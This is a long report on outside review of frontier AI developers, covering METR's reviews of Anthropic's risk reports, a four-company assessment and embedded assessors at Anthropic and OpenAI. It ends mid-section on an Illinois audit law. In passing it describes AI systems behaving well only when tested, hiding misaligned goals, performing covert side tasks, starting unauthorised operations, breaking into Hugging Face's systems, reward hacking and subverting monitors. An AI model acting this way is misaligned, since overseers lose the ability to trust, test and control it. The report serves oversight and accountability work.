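On February 11, 2026, Anthropic sent METR a sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, followed by a revised version on March 3. METR published a review of each and recommended the first to readers. Anthropic again claimed that the risk was very low but not negligible, this time across eight routes.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers the March 3 version, Anthropic gave METR a draft of its internal critique, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that it had cut from the public text. METR thought that publishing the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic and teach the public little, but that the company could have released part of one. Anthropic had cut one passage for "public safety reasons", and METR thought this label should also mention operational security.

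METR agreed with the overall conclusion but had two major objections. One was that Opus 4.6 might recognise artificial test scenarios and behave better in them. Tests had also revealed some low-severity misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, which suggested to METR that the assessment might have missed more. METR therefore marked itself "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from the assessment.

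The other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could *not* do. It relied mainly on a small survey of its own employees, which METR did not trust to catch dangerous new abilities. Anthropic used an employee survey again in its next risk report, and METR examined that survey in much more detail.

Anthropic's private answers changed several of METR's grades. METR at first raised a significant issue about Anthropic's check for training exercises that might reward a model for seeking power, but reduced it to minor after Anthropic described its automated scan and a human review of the results. The scan had failed on 4% of the exercises, but staff did a basic check and found that these looked no worse than the rest.

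In another answer, Anthropic disclosed methodological problems in its experiments on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It said Opus 4.6 probably did worse than the report stated. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's stealth but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. The disclosure is therefore useful evidence about the quality of the company's work in general.

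METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been publicly available for weeks without a major incident.

### The survey of 16 employees

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy introduced regular risk reports, and the company published its first. One section covered the risk that a model could automate research and development (R&D) and speed up harmful advances in AI or other fields. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion.

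Anthropic's argument had three steps:

1. Opus 4.6 is not able, or close to able, to do everything that AI research requires.
2. AI research is the field Anthropic understands best, and it serves as an early sign of what models can do in other fields.
3. Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models are therefore very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

The first step relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because Opus 4.6 scored too well on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work for them to rule much out. The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an "L4", an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, within three months and with modest improvements to the software around it. The company reported, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

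Anthropic gave METR an unpublished supplement containing the survey questions, details of how it had followed up with participants, an internal review of the risk report, and some results from its monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. The questions were very useful because several of the faults METR found were in the survey form itself.

The most serious problem was the choice of answers. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If every employee had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could truthfully have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold, even though a 40% chance is far from a very low risk. Surveying more employees would not have fixed this, which is probably why METR classed the answer options as a significant issue and the small sample as a minor one.

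METR also doubted that employees, however honest, could judge such a question accurately. It had become sceptical of what people report about AI and their work after running randomised trials of AI's effect on software developers, and was especially sceptical when people had to guess the limits of a model they had hardly used.

The survey's wording may have biased employees towards reassuring answers. Anthropic titled the form "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after a safety level in its policy, and stated at the top of the form that the survey was one of its main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The central question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered it reasonable to mention the survey's purpose but thought the framing could bias the replies, and classed this as a minor issue.

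The last problem was that Anthropic followed up only with the five of the 16 employees who had not at first answered "unlikely". It contacted them by direct message and reported that they had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think anyone had pressed them hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. Even if every conversation was fair, the follow-ups could only move the result toward "unlikely", because Anthropic did not ask the other eleven whether they had been too dismissive.

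METR suggested that in future surveys Anthropic let employees enter any percentage, or at least offer an option such as "<1% chance". It also suggested surveying more people, using neutral wording, and reporting how long each person had used the model. METR wanted evidence that would give earlier warning than a survey, too, such as trends in the efficiency of algorithms or in spending on AI research.

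### Gaps in the argument

Even a perfect survey would have left two gaps. One was that Anthropic had not explained why AI research would be the first dangerous field that models automate. METR thought this was likely but wanted an explicit argument, such as a comparison of how models and human experts perform in different sciences. METR had not reviewed the report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, so it acknowledged that they might contain some of the missing evidence.

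The other gap was that AI could become dangerous in this way before it fully automated research. METR described a case in which AI does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyses the results while people still choose the direction of research. Progress could speed up enormously without any model fully replacing the researchers, so on this view Anthropic was wrong to focus on disproving full automation.

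METR graded five claims.

| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | Presentation of evidence | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not graded | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
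| The same would hold if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not graded | Yes |
| Future reports must be more thorough if confidence in the model's limits falls | Sufficient | Not graded | Yes |

METR could accept the third claim while doubting the second because it relied on other evidence. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating any important field of research. Anthropic's private material, including examples of the model's mistakes, also helped but was not enough on its own. With only the original report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. Without the outside evidence, it would have asked for much more information and might have raised some of its objections to critical.

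Much of the evidence that persuaded METR dates from after the release of Opus 4.6, so it could not have informed Anthropic's decision to release the model. METR believes the company's conclusion was right but considers its published reasoning inadequate. An auditor judging Anthropic as an organisation should record both findings, since similar reasoning might lead to a wrong conclusion about the next model.

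A long public record also doesn't help with a model that only a company's own staff use. By the time METR finished its review, Anthropic had built a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

### What changed between the two versions

METR began its review on March 6, 2026, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft on April 14, and delivered two versions on April 27. The original assesses the report as it stood that day, while the updated version assumes corrections that Anthropic was expected to make. METR published both on May 8 and recommends that readers use the original.

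The updated review omits two issues. The significant one concerned the claim that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Anthropic had told METR in correspondence that one of the five employees it contacted never directly answered the question. The company thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. METR proposed more accurate wording, which said that one participant had not directly answered and the other fifteen had put the chance below 50% after follow-up. By subtraction, eleven of those fifteen had given that answer from the start and four only after Anthropic contacted them.

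The minor issue was that the survey asked about "modest" improvements to the surrounding software, but Anthropic's report left out the word "modest", which made the result look slightly stronger than it was.

With these issues gone, METR had no objection to how Anthropic presented its evidence. It kept all its significant objections to the reasoning and still judged the evidence inadequate. One missing answer out of 16 would hardly have changed the outcome, but institutional auditors look for discrepancies like this miscount. Nobody could have found it by testing the model or reading the public report. METR learned of it because Anthropic answered a question candidly.

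Publishing both versions was an improvement on the pilot because anyone can see what Anthropic originally claimed. However, METR updated its grades to reflect corrections it had not yet seen in print. It promised another review if the revised report differed in ways that materially affected its opinions.

### The August 2026 report

In its second risk report, published in August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research "low", though with less conviction, according to the commentary. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its main software.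 The company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

METR reviewed the two sections separately, with very different access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarized their review as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low.

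Anthropic shared a private version of its risk report and extensive other unpublished data with METR for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on November 5, 2026. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it was plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

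The disagreement appears to be about Anthropic's statement, in the public version of the report, that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions and notes that the private one gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

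Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its central estimate but left out the uncertainty. If an estimate of 1.97 could be wrong by 10% either way, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.8 to 2.2, on either side of the threshold of two. Only someone who could read both versions would have noticed that Anthropic had expressed more uncertainty in private than in public. This is probably the clearest benefit of private access in any of the five reviews.

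Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists amendments to the company's policy since the previous risk report, including an updated threshold for automated AI research and changes to how risk reports are governed and reviewed.

Version 3.0 of the policy requires outside review of a risk report only in some cases. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, but it had not done so when Mowshowitz discussed the August report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He urged the trust to request one next time. METR's two reviews therefore seem to have depended on its agreements with Anthropic rather than a request from the trust. The August report also contains a section titled "Claude's review of this risk assessment", which may catch errors but is not independent.

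### Four companies in one assessment

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR made its own assessment of risk instead of grading a company's argument. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR assessed the chance that some of the AI agents these companies used internally between February 16 and March 16, 2026, could start running without human knowledge or permission.

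METR asked each company for access to its most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. It also asked for unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was advancing. METR then wrote a private report for each company. After each company decided which of its unpublished information could be disclosed, METR wrote the public report. The assessment covered a period of time rather than a product launch, so it could include models that were not on sale. METR tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026.

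METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations but could not have made them very hard to find and shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. But they could redact or anonymise any unpublished information about themselves. METR stated at the front of the report that, except where noted, no company had redacted information important to the report's conclusions.

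That statement helps readers, but it relies heavily on METR's judgement. METR decided which redactions were important enough to mention, and acknowledged that companies had removed some interesting supporting details without noting it in the text. Readers can infer that METR would have reached the same conclusions with those details included, but the details could still have been harmful to the companies.

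Companies could also leave silently at any point before approving the use of their information, so outsiders cannot tell whether the four named companies were the only ones that started. xAI, for example, might have refused, withdrawn halfway or never received an invitation. If companies with worse practices were more likely to leave, the four that remained would look better than the industry as a whole. Each company also had some leverage over METR, because it could withdraw if the private report was uncomfortable. METR allowed silent withdrawal to make the pilot possible, and wrote that the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability".

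### Dependence on the companies

In the Frontier Risk Report, METR was unusually frank that its work relies on good relations with companies, and that this had affected both the design of the process and its decisions along the way. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and in some cases left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its assessment. Nobody can check which claims METR left out. It attributes these omissions partly to its need for good relations, although a careful assessor might drop such claims anyway.

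After the pilot review of Anthropic, METR also acknowledged that it had to assume the company was answering many questions in good faith, and it warned that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. The miscounted survey answer illustrates the problem, because Anthropic volunteered an embarrassing fact that a less candid company could have withheld.

These limits are consistent with METR's earlier statement, made after some people took it for an auditor, that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or that it provided meaningful oversight or accountability. Brundage and colleagues nevertheless counted one of its reviews of Anthropic as an audit at the lowest of their four assurance levels. Both descriptions are defensible, because METR's reviews have written grading criteria, an outside assessor and documented findings on each claim, but they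 mostly assess the company's argument and seldom check its records of what its staff did.

Verifying the claims more strictly would be difficult even with better access. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, points out that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. On this account, the terms "verifying" and "auditing" imply more rigour than the science can yet support.

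METR is probably limited less by money than by access. It reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over the six months to August 2026. But AI companies also give it access to models and computing credits, which it uses for engineering and research as well as for evaluations. Keeping confidential information from these companies also creates a security risk. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

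The terms on which METR publishes have improved unevenly.

| Publication | Power to stop it | Redactions |
|---|---|---|
| Review of May 2026 | Anthropic had a veto | Allowed for sensitive information; Anthropic made none |
| Frontier Risk Report | No company could block it, but any could withdraw before approving the use of its information | Allowed for unpublished information; METR noted only those it considered highly relevant |
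| Review of October 20, 2026 | Anthropic had a veto | Allowed anywhere; Anthropic made none |
| Review of November 5, 2026 | METR controlled its own conclusions | Allowed for unpublished information; METR could disclose whether its findings depended on them |

Anthropic does not appear to have used its veto. While METR was working on the May review, Anthropic let it say publicly that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if it had never been published. METR wrote then that it wanted companies to be able to redact future reviews but not block them, yet five months later it was still publishing under a veto. Jurkovic and colleagues explained that Anthropic had engaged them before announcing, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), new terms that would give a METR team access like that of employees.

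Giving METR deeper access has not so far led to more public disclosure. Anthropic removed nothing from METR's lightweight October review. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied the November review, drew on much more private material, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

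## Assessors working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. He proposed embedded assessors so that outsiders could confirm a slowdown. These assessors belong to another organisation but work inside the company with employee-like access. At Anthropic they would see about as much as the company's own risk teams and could publish what they found, Krywko reported. Sam Altman pledged that day that OpenAI would do the same, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

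In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. It cites the incident that July in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and points out that the problem arose long before OpenAI had a finished model to give to outside testers. Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures and controls as much as on the model, and that evaluators can hardly examine those from outside.

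### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). Anthropic gave them company hardware and a workspace, and lets them use its internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as its own risk-assessment team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

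Amodei still reserved the right for Anthropic to redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

Anthropic wants its assessors to be experts in testing frontier models and in how such tests go wrong. It also wants them to be independent, which rules out holding equity in the company or depending on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its first assessment under deep access, but it used free computing credits. METR also can't do this kind of work unless Anthropic gives it access, so it is operationally dependent in at least one ordinary sense.

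Anthropic also names SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, as an evaluator, and was in early discussions with several more organisations, including Hugging Face. The consulting firm Accenture will work through Faculty, its specialist AI business. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists Faculty's tasks as evaluating and attacking models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Most of this work concerns the models, but Anthropic also expects embedded assessors in general to track its decisions, speak to staff and verify that it keeps its safety commitments.

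Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and no standard for what embedded assessors should see or how they should report. If much of Anthropic's investment pays for people who evaluate Anthropic, the company will find it hard to meet its own condition of financial independence. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in their trusting the technology.

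### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its assessment of November 5, METR examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR did the work between August 12 and October 29, mostly before Anthropic announced its new terms. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Over eleven weeks, that is roughly six months of work for one person.

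METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined records that outsiders had not seen. METR's list of these records, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), includes measurements from several stages of training, the computing power used in each area, test scores for internal models, Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up and forecasts for a future model. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also used staffing data and employee surveys.

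Some of these records contain information that a public release would not. Brinsa singles out the date each model became available to most employees, which puts unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. METR got more access than it expected, but Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many tests. METR compared how quickly the score rose before and after October 2025.

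| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same data under other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| An analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using private evidence as well | About twice; 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it |

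The confidence interval understates the real uncertainty because it covers possible error in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. The estimate also changes a lot with the assumed spread of task difficulty, and METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR suggested that the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to these tests than other companies' models are.

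A figure of 1.1 times would mean almost no acceleration, so the published index figures alone do not establish a doubling. METR's confidence in one must come partly from evidence that readers cannot see. AP (2026) summarized the result as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's estimate is narrower, because it covers tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers, and METR is unsure how far the gains extend to messier work.

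It is harder to establish how much of the acceleration comes from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest. Another said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried many more ideas. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The gap between 12 and 2 is another reason to distrust employees' estimates of AI's effects, which were also the weak point of Anthropic's February survey.

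METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though researchers described "signs of life". It also found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. In its formal review, METR had called it plausible that Anthropic's July models crossed an early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, concluding from METR's report and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", in a passage Mowshowitz quotes.

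### What readers can still check

METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

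A reader can still do several things with the public version:

- follow the steps from test scores to the estimate of 1.9, and see how much other choices change it;
- repeat a similar calculation using only models that are on sale;
- compare the result with Anthropic's own published figures, such as an estimate of at least 1.5 times about six weeks earlier, in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5;
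- see which conclusions depend on redacted evidence, and what kind of evidence it was.

The second check is also limited, because nobody outside Anthropic can test the recent internal models it included. Mowshowitz notes that adding those models raised the estimate to about 1.9 times, from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had published with an earlier model. The finding about bottlenecks is almost impossible to check because Anthropic removed the analysis behind it. The 80% figure is METR's subjective judgement, and some of the evidence METR weighed is also missing.

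Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster, according to Brinsa. The argument has some merit, particularly for a company that wants the industry to slow down. But it would apply to almost any good evidence on this subject, since a measurement of how AI speeds up research is likely to be useful to a competitor. Redactions made for this reason will therefore tend to be heaviest where the public most needs the evidence.

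Six weeks before METR published its November report, Cotra argued that outside investigators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions, so that readers have to trust their honesty but not their scientific judgement. She thought METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident had come fairly close to this standard. The November report does not meet it, and METR acknowledged there that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

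METR was going to examine how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Readers would have learned more about Anthropic's conduct from this check than from the speed of its research. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion, so the company can't have been reacting to a bad result from METR. But outsiders still have no verified figure for the share spent on safety, which a company could easily exaggerate.

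### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. Depending on the assessment, they get "some of the same internal resources" as OpenAI's researchers, such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Each agreement covers a specific subject.

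Apollo has the clearest criteria. A team of six will spend four months inside the company, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), investigating whether models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to align or control them. It will test four claims:

1. OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive to subvert those mechanisms.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
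3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Because these claims are written down in advance, readers will be able to check whether Apollo reached a verdict on each. The third has the largest gap between the evidence needed to refute it and the evidence needed to confirm it. A single logged attempt would refute it, but to confirm it Apollo would need logs of all internal use and monitors that would have detected any attempt. For the first stage, OpenAI will supply selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of changes to training, and behaviour that its monitors flagged, and will make available researchers who can explain them. Apollo plans to publish two reports, including a list of questions it could not assess.

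METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. It can sample checkpoints, read the model's attempts at tasks and examine OpenAI's monitoring records. METR chooses what to investigate, but only within that run and the agreed access. The two organisations have also agreed in principle on a second assessment, of the software that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents.

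Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has the shortest assignment, at six weeks from early December. It will examine the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (when a model earns rewards without doing the task as intended). *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists the terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the staff, pays for computing and decides on requests for further access. Transluce takes no payment and will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

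The team will be able to use at least one model that OpenAI has not released, but it can't publish any results about internal-only models. It will send a complete, unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also take disputes to that committee. Direct reporting to the board may be the most useful term in the agreement. In 2023, OpenAI's directors depended for information on a chief executive they did not trust. Directors who receive an outsider's findings directly depend somewhat less on management, even if the public sees only part of those findings.

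Goodfire's work is closer to consulting. The company specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its researchers will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's staff, though they also plan to publish some of what they learn. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence. The arrangement isn't an institutional audit because it has no stated criteria or public verdict.

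### What assessors may repeat from conversations with staff

Apollo can't publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo in an interview that colleagues ignored a warning from the monitoring system during a training run. Apollo could publish this if the warning and the lack of any response appeared in logs it had permission to read. Otherwise, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI refused, readers might learn that Apollo had asked for a statement about monitoring and not received one, but they wouldn't learn about the ignored warning.

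The rule protects OpenAI against second-hand claims like many of those in Ilya Sutskever's 2023 memo about Altman. But it works least well for decisions that nobody wrote down. Although two employees' independent accounts of the same event would normally be decent evidence, Apollo probably could not publish them under this rule without OpenAI's statement or some other proof.

OpenAI also controls who talks to the assessors. It pre-approves certain employees, and Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches it, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who wanted to report misconduct by a manager would probably not go to Apollo. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it has a process for giving them statements about things they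 learn informally.

TechCrunch reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers whom it accused of sharing confidential information with METR. A company is entitled to protect its secrets, and the accusation doesn't prove what the researchers did. But colleagues who heard about the dismissals may avoid an assessor unless the company tells them explicitly what they can discuss.

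### How the two companies' terms compare

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | METR, with SecureBio and Accenture in other roles | Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Size and length | A METR team of six; the assessment published in November took eleven weeks | Apollo: six people for four months; Transluce: six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's risk team | Selected models, records and systems, depending on the assessment |
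| Who sets the questions | METR chose its own methods in November, but Anthropic could refuse requests and dropped one check | Each agreement fixes a subject; METR sets its priorities within one training run |
| Contact with staff | About 15 interviews for the November assessment | Apollo can speak freely only to approved employees |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can redact unpublished information, but not a finding because it is unfavourable | Apollo's terms are similar, with the added rule on attestation; Transluce can publish nothing about internal-only models |
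| What assessors can disclose about redactions | Whether Anthropic made any, and whether findings depended on them | Apollo and Transluce can explain how redactions affected their conclusions |
| Payment | None to METR for the November assessment, but free computing credits | None to Transluce, but free computing |

The companies have fairly similar rules on redaction but differ more in the access they give assessors. That difference is the main reason critics consider OpenAI's programme a retreat from Altman's pledge of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff talk to one another. Von Arx asked readers to imagine being an "employee" with no Slack who could discuss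 the company only with approved colleagues.

The first phase falls short of Altman's promise as he worded it. The critics' best evidence is a statement by Transluce, one of the assessors, that its access "is not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Apollo argued in September that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, then accepted a narrower arrangement in November and called it a pilot "towards" embedded evaluation.

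NPR also reported OpenAI's defence. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they mattered most for checking important safety claims. A spokesperson said that no standards exist for embedded assessments and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce expects a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, although the two sides have not settled the details. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements as better than nothing. He thinks OpenAI may well have met its commitment under the White House accord, a separate pledge that companies signed, but objects that the company cited the accord without mentioning Altman's stronger promise.

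### Independence inside the building

Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, worries that assessors who get a badge and a desk will grow close to the people they should criticise. They go to staff drinks on Fridays, he told Krywko, and those people become "almost your friends". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Even an honest assessor who likes and respects a team may accept its explanation a little sooner, or not ask for another document.

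Jobs are a more concrete tie. During the work at Anthropic, a member of METR's team was discussing a role with the company, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. This was sensible, but few people understand frontier models, and the companies can hire them at any time. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Cooling-off periods, which normally make people wait before moving between assessor and developer, would help more than disclosure alone.

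METR's record offers some evidence against capture. METR lists two exercises, published in March and October 2026, in which its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, though METR has not verified this. At the top of its November report, METR also told the public about Anthropic's redactions.

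That report's main finding is a weaker test of METR's independence than it may seem. It contradicted the impression Anthropic gave in August that AI was speeding up the company's research by less than a factor of two. But Amodei had already argued publicly that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. A finding that Anthropic's leaders rejected, such as evidence that they had ignored a warning or misdescribed a safeguard, would be a stronger test.

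Redactions make it harder to tell whether assessors have been captured by the companies they assess. Cotra argues that publishing the evidence lets other scientists distinguish rigorous evaluators from overly friendly ones. Without that evidence, readers who suspect that METR was too kind to Anthropic can examine little besides METR's reputation. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That seems too strong, since even a government inspector would keep some security details secret. Edwards argues more narrowly that companies will decide what to remove more for commercial and political reasons than for technical ones. The problem could be partly remedied by letting a second outside body, which doesn't need future access, read the full text and rule on disputed redactions.

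Small teams also limit what these assessments can cover. Two and a half people could not have examined most of what happens at a company like Anthropic in eleven weeks, and METR confined itself to one question. Apollo will have much more time at OpenAI, about 24 person-months if all six members work full time, but it too has a single broad subject. None of these assignments covers how executives decide to release a model. Narrow questions make good use of scarce experts, as long as nobody treats the answers as a judgment of the whole company.

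Testing models from inside a company may also skew the results. Krywko writes that Transluce reported in August 2026 that models adapt their behaviour to the person they believe they are talking to, and that they tended to answer employees of AI companies more cautiously. The effects were small on average, but an assessor using a company account might see slightly better behaviour than the public does. Records of what models did in earlier training and everyday use avoid part of this problem, because nobody produced them for the assessor.

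Companies can also end an assessor's access whenever they want. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, and concern for good relations had already influenced what it left out of its four-company report. Expelling a well-known assessor would attract attention, however, particularly if the company had publicly promised openness. This discourages companies from ending access entirely more than it discourages them from refusing single requests, though Transluce's plan to publish every refusal should help.

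Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should see METR's full report. Anthropic could not simply decline a subpoena as it can decline a request from METR. Members of Congress would still need experts to interpret what they received, and some of the few people who can do this already work for the assessors.

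## Laws and pledges that require outside auditors

Anthropic and OpenAI let in outside assessors voluntarily, and either company could dismiss them. From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California has passed rules for auditors but does not require developers to hire one, and Virginia has ordered a study. Six companies have told the White House that they will each hire an auditor by the end of 2026.

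### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The Senate voted 52 to 5 for the bill and the House voted 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

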